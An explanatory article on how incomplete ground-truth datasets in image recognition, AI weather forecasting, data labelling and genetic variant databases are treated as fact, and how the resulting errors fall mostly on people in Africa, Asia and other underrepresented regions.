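# When gaps in AI training data are treated as fact, and how this affects non-Western populations

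## What ground truth is, and how a gap in data can pass for a fact

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of values that developers treat as correct when they train or grade a model. It might be a list of what each photograph shows, for a system that recognises objects, or a record of past weather, for a weather model. People make these records by choosing what to photograph or measure, drawing up the categories and deciding who fills them in. Much of this work has drawn on material from Europe and North America, though the finished systems are used almost everywhere. Homes, genes, languages and opinions from the rest of the world are underrepresented in the data or missing from it. Engineers sometimes know about such a gap and allow for it, but sometimes they lose sight of it and treat the incomplete record as correct.

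### Labels, training and test scores

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or temperature readings. A label is the answer that goes with one example, such as "bed" for a photograph of a bed. According to TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026), an introduction for people who work with data, a model learns by making a prediction from an input, comparing it with the label and adjusting itself according to the difference. Training repeats these steps many times. Developers then test the model on examples held back from training, and its test score is the share it gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and answers for comparing models.

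Labels are therefore used twice, first to train the model and then to score it. If the training and test labels contain the same mistake, a model that repeats it will outscore one that avoids it.

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) predicts the next word in text gathered mostly from the web. The word that actually follows counts as the correct answer, in place of an ordinary label, so whoever selects the text in effect selects the answers. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech to train on, no matter how many people speak it, and so supplies few of these answers.

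A test score is an average, so it depends on what goes into the test. Take 100 photographs, 95 from one region and 5 from another, and a model that is right 97% of the time on the first group and 40% of the time on the second:

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40% = 94.15%

The model's overall score is 94%. It would be 68.5% if each region supplied half the photographs, and about 51% if the second region supplied four fifths of them. If the model got every photograph from the second region wrong, its overall score would fall by only two points. Doubling its accuracy there, from 40% to 80%, would raise the overall score by two points, about the same as going from 97% to 99% in the first region. A team that wants a better overall score therefore has little reason to look at the second region.

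This is underrepresentation, which means that a group or place has a smaller share of the data than of the population the system should serve. Reporting each region's score separately would expose it, though with five photographs, each answer changes the regional score by 20 points. Omission means that a group, object, language or category is absent from the data, so there is no separate score to report. Both calculations also assume that the labels are correct. If the person who labelled the five photographs did not recognise what was in them, the 40% may reflect the labeller's errors as much as the model's.

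### A term from aerial reconnaissance

The phrase "ground truth" in this sense comes from remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth from aircraft and satellites. *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) traces it to military reconnaissance in the 1960s. A footnote in a February 1964 document in the CIA's archive defines it as finding out the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. Another document, from January 1964, uses the phrase without explanation, so it is probably older.

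An analyst who thinks that an aerial image shows wheat can send someone to the field. That visit is an outside check, a comparison with independently collected evidence. Roger Hoffer objected to the term "ground truth" as early as 1972, writing in a NASA report that mistakes in fieldwork had sometimes made the "ground truth" false. He preferred "surface observations". Woodhouse describes "ground truth" as a colloquial name for what measurement standards call the "accepted reference value", a value that people agree to compare against, usually because they think it less uncertain than the measurement under test.

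The term has since spread to fields where there is no physical site to check. Woodhouse counted about 6,000 articles that use it in remote sensing and about 22,000 in computer science and engineering. Its meaning has also changed. The analyst used ground truth to test a reading of an aerial image. In machine learning, the term usually means the set of answers treated as correct, and often nobody has checked those answers against the world.

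### How people make a ground truth

*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), by the science-studies scholar Florian Jaton, follows a group of scientists designing an algorithm for saliency detection, the task of picking out the parts of an image that draw people's attention. The scientists first had to define the problem together, which took a long time and produced a reference database that they used both to shape the algorithm and to measure its performance. Jaton uses the term "ground truthing" for this work of deciding what the problem is, what the inputs are, and which outputs will count as right.

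*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) builds on this and collects examples of the choices people make when they build datasets. Some of these choices concern what to collect and in what form. In the 1990s, the makers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers of the time could not handle larger ones. Thousands of digit classifiers trained on the small images still cannot read the originals. When dataset makers cannot record what they care about, they choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. For example, a survey may count a household's possessions to estimate how poor it is.

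The choice of categories matters as much. One team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 kinds of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When they grouped the same pixels into 5 broader kinds, which are easier to tell apart, accuracy rose to 92%.

A well-known dataset, with labels taken from a field guide to North American mushrooms, sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Mushrooms of unknown edibility went into the poisonous class, and nobody preserved a record of which ones they were. This is a sensible rule for someone picking mushrooms to eat, but a model trained on the data learns to label mushrooms "poisonous" even when nobody had established whether they were, and those answers count as correct when it is tested.

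Then someone has to apply the categories. For ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, about 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries checked whether a picture contained a given thing, which somebody else had chosen. An image went into the final set if enough of them agreed that it did.

### What a majority vote removes

When labellers disagree, the usual rule is to keep the majority's label. Suppose a platform wants to label comments as offensive or harmless, and 20% of its labellers belong to a group that hears an insult in a certain word. If five randomly chosen labellers read each comment, one containing that word is labelled offensive only when at least three of them belong to the group, which happens about 6% of the time. With eleven labellers, it happens about 1% of the time. Adding labellers per comment, a natural way to improve a dataset, therefore makes the minority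 reading rarer in the finished labels. If "harmless" wins and the developers publish only that label, the dataset doesn't show that the comment was disputed, and a model that predicts "offensive" is marked wrong.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and found that treating disagreement as noise is standard practice. The usual agreement statistics encourage this, because dropping the labellers or items that diverge is an easy way to raise them. Some disagreement disappears even before the vote, because workers who fear that a client will refuse to pay them guess what the client wants and give that answer. In one experiment included in the review, changing the demographic make-up of simulated juries changed 14% of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic. That is a large effect for a choice that few datasets record,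 though most verdicts did not change.

A lone vote is sometimes just a mistake. Labellers get tired and misread things, and some questions, such as whether a photograph contains a human face, have a right answer. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) raises the same worry about minority labellers, but adds that a developer may have good reason to keep personal reactions out, for instance when the labels are supposed to follow a platform's written policy. It advises developers to decide beforehand whether a task calls for personal reactions, and to consider releasing individual answers alongside the merged one. Later users can then see where labellers disagreed and judge for themselves whether the disagreement was noise.

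### The reference and the weather outside

In weather forecasting, researchers can check how far the reference data differ from actual conditions by comparing them with thermometer readings. ERA5, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather over a global grid. The centre feeds more than ten million observations a day into a physical forecasting model, which fills in the places and hours that nobody measured. Nearly all AI weather models are trained at least partly on ERA5, and researchers commonly score them against it too.

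*MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) scored seven AI models over India against ERA5 and against 458 ground stations of the Indian Meteorological Department, and the models tended to do best against the data they had learned from. For surface temperature and wind in 2022, errors against the stations were 15–45% larger than errors against ERA5, and roughly twice as large for forecasts about two weeks ahead. Microsoft's Aurora was a partial exception because it came closest to the European centre's high-resolution forecasts, which were among its many training sources, but it too did worst against the stations.

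The rainfall results are odder, because two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, matched ERA5 more closely than they matched India's official rainfall record. That record draws on up to 6,995 rain gauges, while ERA5 uses no precipitation data from India. The models had learned a reconstruction of Indian rainfall made without India's rain measurements, and testing them against ERA5 would have made this look like skill.

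The models account for only part of the 15–45%. A station measures one point, while each of the models' grid cells averages over a square about 25 km across, so even a perfect forecast for the square would differ slightly from the thermometer reading. Gupta and colleagues also suspect that the gauges undercount rain because of wind, splashing and wide spacing.

*Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) uses simulated maps to show that a model's score generally comes out too high if the model and the reference tend to go wrong in the same places, and usually too low if their mistakes are independent. By that rule, the ERA5 scores probably make the models look more accurate than they are, and the station scores probably make them look somewhat less accurate, with the real errors in between.

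Errors in a reference distort rare classes the most. In one of the simulations, 1% of cases truly belonged to the class of interest, and the reference was 86% accurate, which made it more accurate than the model it was used to evaluate. Because the reference wrongly assigned 14% of the other cases to the class, it showed the class in 14.7% of all cases, almost fifteen times the true rate.

### How firmly people take data for truth

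The weakest way of treating data as true is to use it as a working reference and state its limits. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight AI climate models, using ERA5 as "reference ground truth". The same sentence warns that observations only poorly constrain some of ERA5, including surface precipitation and certain climate trends. The paper also states that no definitive ground truth exists for its simulations of a world with warmer seas. Because these limits are stated, readers can give less weight to the results they affect.

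Perhaps more often, the limits go unstated. The people who made the reference may have known them, but later users cannot allow for limits that nobody told them about. Högberg and colleagues cite a collection of MRI scans in which undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. Performance fell by 47% when researchers applied the model to newly collected scans. The mushroom labels are another example of unstated limits.

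The strongest form is an output that reaches users as plain fact, or that a company acts on as if it were one. *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, mentions that social media platforms have censored the Arabic word "shaheed" (martyr) because someone had categorised it as harmful, although people use it for many kinds of death, including death from illness. The piece gives no count of removals. At this stage, the person whose post disappears never sees the label or the dispute about it. Treating a product of human choices as a plain fact about the world is called reification. A dataset can go from the weakest form to the strongest without anyone changing it, by passing to people further and further from those who built it.

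### Whether "constructed" means "wrong"

Högberg and colleagues conclude that people construct every ground truth, including instrument readings, because someone decides where to put the instrument and how often to read it. They answer four objections to this view, some more convincingly than others.

They reply to the objection that these datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts by saying that each step had alternatives, and that other choices would have produced a different ground truth. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a record can be one of several possible records and still be the best.

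Experts (or crowds) may not be reliable enough to settle what the ground truth is. Doctors disagree with one another about the same scan, and with their own earlier readings. Expert reliability also varies with how hard a category is to identify. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* cites a study of Amazonian landscape in which expert interpreters agreed 86% of the time on average, but 92% of the time on primary forest and only 49% on forest that had grown back.

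A third objection is that more data will fix the problem. Högberg and colleagues agree that more data may help a model across different settings, but deny that it can remove the element of choice. The objection is largely right about gaps in coverage, since 500 photographs from the second region would be much better than five. But the extra photographs would not help if the list of categories had no entry for what they show.

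The last objection is that documenting all this is a burden. They reply that anyone who wants to use a ground truth reliably needs the documentation, and that the burden has to be weighed against the consequences of trusting a model that does not fit. They quantify neither, and the balance surely differs between a classifier for holiday photos and one for tumours.

A ground truth can be constructed without being wrong, and if people construct every reference, being constructed can't be what makes some of them bad. The maps of Mars with 14 and with 5 kinds of terrain are both constructions, and which one is better depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions. Jaton (2021) similarly argues in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* that the biases in a ground-truth dataset are not bad in themselves, because they define what a model has to learn and make it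 possible to measure performance. A ground truth is wrong when it conflicts with good outside evidence, as it would if a mushroom in the poisonous class turned out to be edible, and it is unfit when it lacks a distinction its users need. Showing either one requires comparing the ground truth with that evidence or those needs, and the fact that people constructed it is only a reason to make the comparison.

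### Three questions, and two names for most of the world

We can ask three questions about any dataset that serves as ground truth. What is missing from it? Is the skewed data treated as the correct answer in training, in testing or in what users see? Has anyone checked it against an outside source? For rainfall over India, the gauge readings are missing from ERA5, ERA5 supplies the answers in training and commonly in scoring, and Gupta and colleagues have checked it against outside data. For the mushrooms, the class "unknown" is missing, the two remaining labels are used in both training and testing, and nobody knows how many published results would change if the third class were restored. The same questions apply to photographs of kitchens, databases of genetic variants and school examinations.

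Most of the people harmed by such gaps live in the Majority World, a term for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Pacific and most of Asia, where most of the world's people live. The term is an alternative to "Global South", which is an awkward name for countries like India that lie north of the equator. "Non-Western" is vaguer and usually means everywhere outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand.

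Both names can mislead. Japan and China are non-Western, but both are well documented, with a great deal of digital text and large research communities. People in Latin America write mainly in two European languages. Within any country, people in cities tend to leave more digital traces than people in villages, and poor or Indigenous communities in the United States can be as poorly represented in a dataset as people abroad. Munir and colleagues ran into the problem with these names when they sorted their 346 papers by place. They found that 73% dealt with the Global North and 10% with the Global South, and they put East Asia in a small regional category of its own. A dataset can also lack records that exist elsewhere, as with the publicly available readings from India's rain gauges.

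## Household objects that image recognition misses

Developers often train image classifiers, models that name what a photograph shows, on free public collections because taking or buying photographs is expensive. Two of the best known collections are ImageNet (2009) and Open Images (2016). In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google checked where the pictures in both came from. They could trace the origin of only some pictures in each collection. Of those, about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States. China and India, then the two most populous countries, supplied about 1% and 2%.

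The team then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to search the web for pictures that matched certain labels and came from a community they identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet was likely to label their pictures of bridegrooms "chain mail". The researchers traced which parts of these pictures the classifier relied on most, and were surprised to find that it was the face, rather than the wedding clothes, in every case they checked. For some labels, such as "infielder" (a baseball position) and "Captain America", the searchers struggled to find any picture from their own community.

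This test may have understated the problem. Web search relies partly on image classifiers, so the pictures that classifiers handle worst may never have appeared in the search results.

### Soap in Nepal

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook (2019) used photographs from Dollar Street instead of web search. Dollar Street is a collection that aims to show how people live at different incomes. Photographers took pictures of everyday things such as beds, stoves and toothbrushes in 264 homes in 54 countries. The collection also gives each household's monthly consumption in US dollars, adjusted for local prices. The researchers dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item" and kept 20,455 photographs in 117 categories.

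They ran six recognition systems on these photographs in 2019. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a model trained on a public dataset from the Chinese company Tencent. Each system gave its five best guesses, and human judges decided whether any matched Dollar Street's label. All the judges lived in the United States. The researchers acknowledge that this may bias the results, but consider the effect very small.

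All six systems did worse on objects from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500. The differences between countries were larger, with accuracy in Somalia and Burkina Faso about 15 to 20 percentage points below that in the United States. For a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home on $288 a month, every system's first guess was "food", and Amazon's also suggested "burger". The systems also made mistakes on soap in a British home on $1,890 a month, though IBM's suggested "soap dispenser" after "gas tank" and "storage tank".

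DeVries and colleagues proposed two causes. One is that the training collections contain too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. The other is that dataset builders usually start from a list of English words and search the web for pictures tagged with them. Searching for "wedding" on the photo site Flickr returns visibly different pictures in English and in Hindi, and the English search misses pictures tagged only in Hindi. Some household items and styles of clothing have no English name, so they never become categories.

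### What the misread photographs have in common

Neither study measured which features of the photographs caused the systems' errors. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, had annotators compare about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of the same kind of object. The annotators marked how each photograph differed, choosing from 16 features such as colour, pose, background and texture. They marked most features about equally often at every income level, but marked texture on 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

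The researchers then looked at the mistakes of several models, including CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP takes a picture and a piece of text and scores how well they match. To use it as a classifier, a researcher writes a short text for each category and takes the best match. Its accuracy fell by 25.7% between high-income and low-income homes, even when any of five guesses could count. For each feature, the researchers calculated an error ratio:

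error ratio = (share of mistakes with the feature − share of all photographs with it) ÷ share of all photographs with it

Unusual texture was 88% more common in the photographs CLIP misread than in all photographs. Occlusion, where something blocks part of the object, was 76% more common. In photographs from low-income homes and from Africa, darker lighting was also among the features most associated with mistakes.

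These are correlations, but one experiment supports the result for texture. A model trained to rely less on texture scored 29.3% on the photographs from low-income households that annotators had marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary model of the same design. Its overall accuracy was less than a percentage point higher.

For each category, the team chose as typical the pictures that a model trained on ImageNet had classified correctly with the most confidence. A texture therefore counts as "unusual" if it differs from the textures in those pictures. This comparison is reasonable for explaining the models' errors, but it would be a mistake to read the 10.2% as a fact about poor people's furniture.

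Gustafson and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy on a category had little to do with how many training pictures ImageNet held for it. Missing data could still explain the errors, because a collection with many pictures of sofas may include few from poor homes.

### The list of permitted answers

An ordinary image classifier can assign only labels from a fixed list. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and a model trained on it divides 100% of its confidence among them, whatever the photograph shows. If "calabash" (a dried gourd that people use as a bowl or bottle) isn't on the list, the model cannot label one correctly, however many photographs of calabashes its developers collect.

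Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, measured how often this happens. They gave each object pictured in a later, larger release of Dollar Street, with 38,479 photographs from 63 countries, its own name, where Dollar Street had filed clay pots and cooler boxes, for example, under "refrigerator". They then took the 100 objects that appeared least often and looked for them in the category lists of seven image datasets.

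| Dataset | Categories | Of the 100 rare objects, number listed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Images | 19,868 | 61 |
| LVIS | 1,230 | 28 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8 |
| Dollar Street | 291 | 5 |
| COCO | 80 | 2 |
| YFCC100M (artefacts) | 325 | 1 |
| GeoDE | 40 | 0 |

Thirty-four of the objects are on none of the lists. GeoDE's zero is striking because the dataset was designed to be geographically diverse, using photographs requested from people around the world. But it has only 40 categories and could never have covered most of the 100 objects, which partly excuses the zero. ImageNet's omissions are harder to excuse because it has 1,000 categories, including chain mail, and LVIS lists more than three times as many of the objects with only slightly more categories.

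The counts are rough because Nwatu and colleagues matched names by spelling, so an object listed under a synonym could count as missing. "Rare" here means rare in Dollar Street, which doesn't measure how many people own an object such as a calabash.

ImageNet's list also affects how researchers use Dollar Street as a test. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) follows the common method of matching Dollar Street's topics to ImageNet categories and excluding those without a match. This left 96 topics and 21,000 photographs for testing the models. Excluding some topics is reasonable, since no classifier could be expected to identify a family's "most loved item". But Dollar Street is valuable as an outside check because it was collected independently of ImageNet, and this method leaves out objects that ImageNet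 doesn't name.

One way to widen the list is to build it from many languages instead of English alone. Models like CLIP learn from pictures paired with text from the web, and some developers choose the pairs by searching the text for words from a long list of concepts. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced an English list of about 500,000 entries with separate lists for more than 300 languages, drawn from Wikipedia and from WordNet, a kind of dictionary that groups words by meaning. Its largest model scored 81.3% on ImageNet, compared with 80.5% for the same design trained only on English, although a smaller model got worse in English. At the larger size, then, developers did not have to discard other languages to protect performance in English. But a language with a small Wikipedia still contributes few concepts.

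### Labelling by function

As a different remedy, Nwatu and colleagues suggest labelling objects by what people do with them. A bed, a Nepalese charpai (a light bedstead) and a Malawian straw mat look quite different, but people sleep on all three. The new labels for a photograph of the mat keep its topic, "bed", and add a description, "object used for sleeping", and a specific name, "straw mat". The same object can have several functions. Charcoal is used as cooking fuel in one photograph from Togo and for cleaning teeth in one from Malawi.

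GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and two other AI models captioned the photographs and picked out the objects' names. The researchers spot-checked the results and rewrote 1,458 names by hand. They also asked 21 people in seven countries whether a sample of the descriptions fitted the photographs, and the respondents said yes 90% of the time. That survey didn't cover the names, and the count of 100 rare objects depends on them. A captioning model that has rarely seen a calabash may well call it a bowl. The team had a much better check for the published atlas of 288 objects and 46 functions, because they found at least one source, nearly always ethnographic, for each pairing of object and function.

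To test the idea, they had CLIP rank every photograph by how well it matched a topic's name. If 200 photographs belonged to the topic, they took CLIP's top 200 and counted how many of those belonged. They did this separately for richer and poorer homes, then repeated it with the description of the function instead of the name. Across 270 topics, the gap in accuracy between the two income groups shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. With SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, it shrank by 11.

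Overall, though, CLIP found fewer of the right photographs. When the researchers asked for an object that cleans dishes, it returned plates and cutlery. The 6-point reduction in the gap needs to be read with this in mind, because a gap can shrink even when results get worse for both groups. If scores of 60% and 40% fall to 50% and 36%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. Text that gave both name and function, such as "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better, finding markedly more of the right photographs from poorer homes and slightly fewer from richer ones. That seems a more useful result than the 6-point reduction, although the paper gives it less prominence.

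### How newer models score

CLIP was already old when Nwatu and colleagues tested it. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained newer models on up to 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as the largest earlier dataset. Their largest model misidentified the object in 4.8% of GeoDE's photographs and 47.4% of Dollar Street's. The two datasets cover different object categories as well as different homes, so these error rates are not directly comparable. But a developer who tested only on GeoDE would conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

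Increasing the training data from 10 billion pairs to 100 billion cut the error rate on Dollar Street only from 48.6% to 47.4%. The paper reports larger gains in "cultural diversity", but on Dollar Street these come mostly from a different task, guessing the country where a photograph was taken. A model can improve at this without getting better at naming the objects in the photograph. The error rate on the country task fell from 59.1% to 53.7%.

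The paper also concludes that the extra data reduces disparities between groups, but the evidence for that on Dollar Street is weak. As the training data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, the accuracy gap between income groups shrank for the smallest of three models, grew for the middle one, and barely changed for the largest, from 32.2 points to 32.1. With the full 100 billion pairs, the gap increased with model size, from 29.0 points for the smallest model to 30.4 for the middle one and 32.1 for the largest.

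*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, September 2026) reports a similar pattern in 27 ImageNet classifiers. The paper proposes a way to predict how well a model will handle unfamiliar pictures, using only familiar ones. The predictions closely tracked accuracy on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. Models with better predicted scores also tended to have wider gaps, in percentage points, between high-income and low-income homes, but the gap relative to overall performance showed no significant change. Suppose one model gets 60% right in rich homes and 30% in poor ones, while a better model gets 80% and 40%. The gap grows from 30 to 40 points, but the poor score is half the rich score both times.

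Which measure matters depends on the use. A blind person who relies on an app to identify things around the house is better off with 40% accuracy than 30%, even if the neighbours get 80%. A company deciding whether its product works everywhere also needs to consider the difference between groups. Mahbub and Biswas conclude that current designs improve results for all groups without closing the gap, which fits their figures. The relative gap did tend to narrow, however. With 27 models, the correlation (−0.378) falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, so a small improvement is possible.

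None of these results covers the chat models of 2026 that accept photographs. Such models can answer in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. But many multimodal models process images through a component similar to CLIP, as Chuang and colleagues note, and a weakness in that component could affect the whole model. Testing chat models on Dollar Street's photographs would help show whether it does.

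### Income or region

The studies may not have separated the effects of poverty from those of place, because Dollar Street's sample makes this difficult. By Gustafson and colleagues' count, it has no photographs from low-income homes in Europe, while Africa supplies 56% of the low-income photographs and only 6% of the high-income ones. Comparing poor homes with rich ones therefore partly means comparing Africa with Europe.

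To separate the effect of income from that of place, DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 2,221 photographs from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so place cannot be the whole explanation. However, the sample had only around 200 photographs in each income group, and richer Indian households may differ from poorer ones in other ways, such as living in cities. It is harder to show that place matters once income is held constant. Error rates on GeoDE were low, and Wang and colleagues' largest model had a gap of only 2.7 points between regions, which suggests that place may not matter much for common objects. But GeoDE's contributors needed a camera and an internet connection, so they were probably not the poorest people in their countries.

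Whether income or geography explains the errors may matter little to the people affected, since a family in rural Burkina Faso is both poor and far from where most training pictures are taken. It matters a good deal to developers, because if income is the main cause, buying photographs from middle-class homes in Lagos and Jakarta will help less than they hope.

### When the label is the mistake

The other, more fundamental objection is that some answers counted as errors may be correct and the dataset's labels wrong. If a model labels a straw mat "mat", that counts as an error because Dollar Street's label is "bed". So does labeling a clay pot "pot" when the dataset's label is "refrigerator". DeVries and colleagues noted the refrigerator problem themselves, in a supplement that lists the categories with the largest gaps between rich and poor.

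Nwatu and colleagues found that Dollar Street's topics did not match the objects pictured in 38% of cases on average, though GPT-4o made the comparison and may have been too strict. Gustafson and colleagues used human annotators, who disputed the label on 18.1% of photographs. The team sent these photographs to a second group of raters from several continents, and on average nearly half of their answers also rejected the label. This suggests that raters would reject the label on roughly 9% of all the photographs. Among the disputed photographs, the second group's rejection rate was 83.5% for refrigerators and 79.3% for toothbrushes, but 10% for medication.

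Raters from the region where a photograph was taken rejected 49.1% of the disputed labels, and raters from elsewhere rejected 46.8%. Local raters might have been expected to reject fewer, since they are more likely to recognise a local bed. Gustafson and colleagues infer that regional differences in perception are not an important source of variation in the dataset. That inference is reasonable but limited, because a region here can be a whole continent, and a paid annotator in a Nigerian city may be nearly as unfamiliar with a poor household in Malawi as an American would be.

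Some of the measured gap is probably an artefact of the labels. How much depends on how many of the rejected labels belong to poor homes, and the refrigerators suggest that poor homes have more than an even share. But bad labels can't explain all of the gap, because identifying soap as food or a bridegroom as chain mail is wrong under any system of labelling.

Dollar Street's labels make sense for a website that shows how families at different incomes keep food cool, because they group the clay pot with the refrigerator. The trouble began when researchers used them as the correct answers in a test of object names. Nwatu and colleagues have published a re-annotated dataset that gives both the topic and the object's own name for each photograph. Someone could use it to score models again, accepting either "bed" or "straw mat" but still marking "food" wrong for soap.

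## Genetic variants missing from reference databases

Medical genetics laboratories take a variant's absence from a database as a sign that it may cause disease. An omission can therefore do more harm here than in an image dataset, where it leaves a classifier unable to name the missing object.

A genetic variant is a place where someone's DNA differs from a standard reference sequence. Each person has millions of them, nearly all harmless. When a patient has an unexplained illness that seems inherited, a laboratory can read the patient's DNA and look for the one or two variants responsible. The laboratory narrows the search with a reference database, which records how often each variant occurs in a large sample of people. One leading database, the Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD), combines DNA data from hundreds of thousands of people.

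The laboratory then labels a variant "pathogenic" (disease-causing), "benign" (harmless) or "of uncertain significance". *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* (Sharo, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main collections of these labels. ClinVar, which the US National Institutes of Health created in 2013, is free and gets most of its entries from clinical laboratories. The Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD) is a commercial product. Its staff take entries from published papers, and it does not record benign variants.

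Frequency matters because a variant that one person in twenty carries cannot cause a severe disease that affects one in 50,000. Under American guidelines from 2015, a frequency above 5% is enough to call a variant benign. The reverse inference, that a variant nobody has seen in the general population is more likely to be harmful, is reasonable because natural selection keeps harmful variants rare. But a variant can also be missing because nobody sampled the people who carry it.

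### The chance of missing a harmless variant

People have two copies of most of their DNA, so a sample of n people contains 2n copies. If a fraction f of the copies in a population carry a variant, the chance that a random sample misses it is:

chance of missing it = (1 − f)²ⁿ

A harmless variant with a frequency of 0.5% has about a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of being absent from a sample of 100 people, and practically no chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000.

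| People sampled | Frequency 0.5% | Frequency 0.1% | Frequency 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 14% | 82% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

These figures hold only if the sample comes from the population that carries the variant. If a database covers 100,000 people but only 100 of them belong to the one population where the variant occurs, the chance of missing it is still 37%. If one copy turns up, the database shows a frequency of one in 200,000, a thousandth of the true frequency in that population. Guidelines from 2018 partly address this by accepting a high frequency in any one continental group as proof that a variant is benign, provided the database holds at least 2,000 copies of the gene from that group.

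Continental groups are still very broad. The African ancestry in databases like gnomAD is mostly West African, largely because much of it comes from African Americans. One version of gnomAD included 8,128 people of African ancestry among about 107,000, which would be plenty to detect a variant with a frequency of 0.5% if they were a representative sample of Africa.

### Mistaken heart-disease reports

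Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, affects about one person in 500 and can kill young athletes without warning. Between 2005 and 2007, a laboratory in Boston sent seven patients reports that listed one of two genetic variants as pathogenic or presumed pathogenic. All seven patients were of African or unspecified ancestry. The laboratory later relabelled both variants as benign.

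The study that first linked one of these variants to the disease compared patients in France with only 100 people without the disease. About 1.57% of copies of the gene in Black Americans carry the variant, compared with 0.012% in white Americans. By the formula above, the variant would be absent from 98% of comparison groups of 100 white Americans, but from only 4% of groups of 100 Black Americans.

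The editorial *Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusiveness in Genetic Analysis* (Brunt and Northrup, 2023) mentions five variants linked to this disease that turned out to be more common in Black than in white Americans, which was evidence that they were not pathogenic. About 27% of Black Americans carry the most common of the five, but the disease affects only about 0.2% of people. If that variant caused the disease, more than 99% of carriers would still have to be unaffected. Two of the five came from studies that compared Japanese patients with Japanese controls. The mistake can therefore happen without a European reference group, whenever the people in the comparison differ from the patients doctors later apply the label to.

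A mistaken report can affect a whole family. Relatives who carry the harmless variant may go through years of heart checks and give up sport, while relatives who lack it may stop having checks they need. It is unclear how often this happened. The Boston records cover 13 patients with these two variants, most of whom did have the disease, and do not show whether anyone contacted the families after the correction.

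### How far the labels have improved

Sharo and colleagues tested the labels on 2,504 adults from around the world whose DNA the 1000 Genomes Project had published. They looked at 80 genes associated with metabolic diseases that doctors screen for at birth. These diseases affect about one baby in 3,200, and many are disabling or fatal without treatment, so the researchers expected less than one case among the adults. If the labels implied many more, they were probably wrong.

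By ClinVar's labels, eight adults were affected in 2014 and one in 2020, although the number of labels had grown several times over. False alarms per label fell by 97%. By HGMD's "disease-causing" labels, 37 adults were affected in 2014 and 11 in 2020. Twenty-five of the 37 had African ancestry, though people of African ancestry made up only 26% of the sample, and none had European ancestry. By 2020 this skew was no longer significant. It persisted when the researchers added HGMD's less certain labels, by which 157 adults were affected, including 94 with African ancestry. After the researchers removed common variants, as the 2018 guidelines recommend, that skew was no longer significant either.

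One label that changed was for a variant in the MMAB gene. ClinVar listed it in 2016 as a cause of a severe metabolic disease, citing articles from 2002 and 2006 whose comparison groups did not have the variant. The articles did not give those groups' ancestry. In people of African ancestry, about 1% of copies of the gene carry the variant. A child needs two faulty copies to fall ill, so if the variant caused the disease, it would do so in about one in 10,000 births in this group (0.01 × 0.01). The disease occurs in fewer than one in 50,000 births, and doctors have not seen it more often in people of African ancestry. By the end of 2020, ClinVar listed the evidence as conflicting.

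Better frequency data have led to many such corrections. According to Brunt and Northrup, Rosamilia and colleagues found that differences in frequency between populations led to downgrades for 29% of the re-evaluated variants in genes for heart-muscle disease. But the corrections may not benefit all populations equally. Sharo and colleagues found that ClinVar was more likely to withdraw a firm label from variants common in European and South Asian people, perhaps because more laboratories had examined them. Their test counts only false positives in well-studied genes, so it cannot show how many harmful variants the databases still lack.

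### More candidates for some patients

*Missing genetic diversity impacts variant prioritisation for rare disorders* (Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues, 2024) measured how the gaps in gnomAD affect patients today. It studied 29,425 people with rare diseases in Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, grouped by how closely their DNA resembled that of different populations. Patients with East African ancestry had an average of 161 protein-altering variants that were missing from gnomAD, compared with 46 for those with north-west European ancestry. Only one or two variants usually explain a rare disease, so even in a patient with 46 missing variants, a variant's absence from gnomAD is not strong evidence that it causes the disease.

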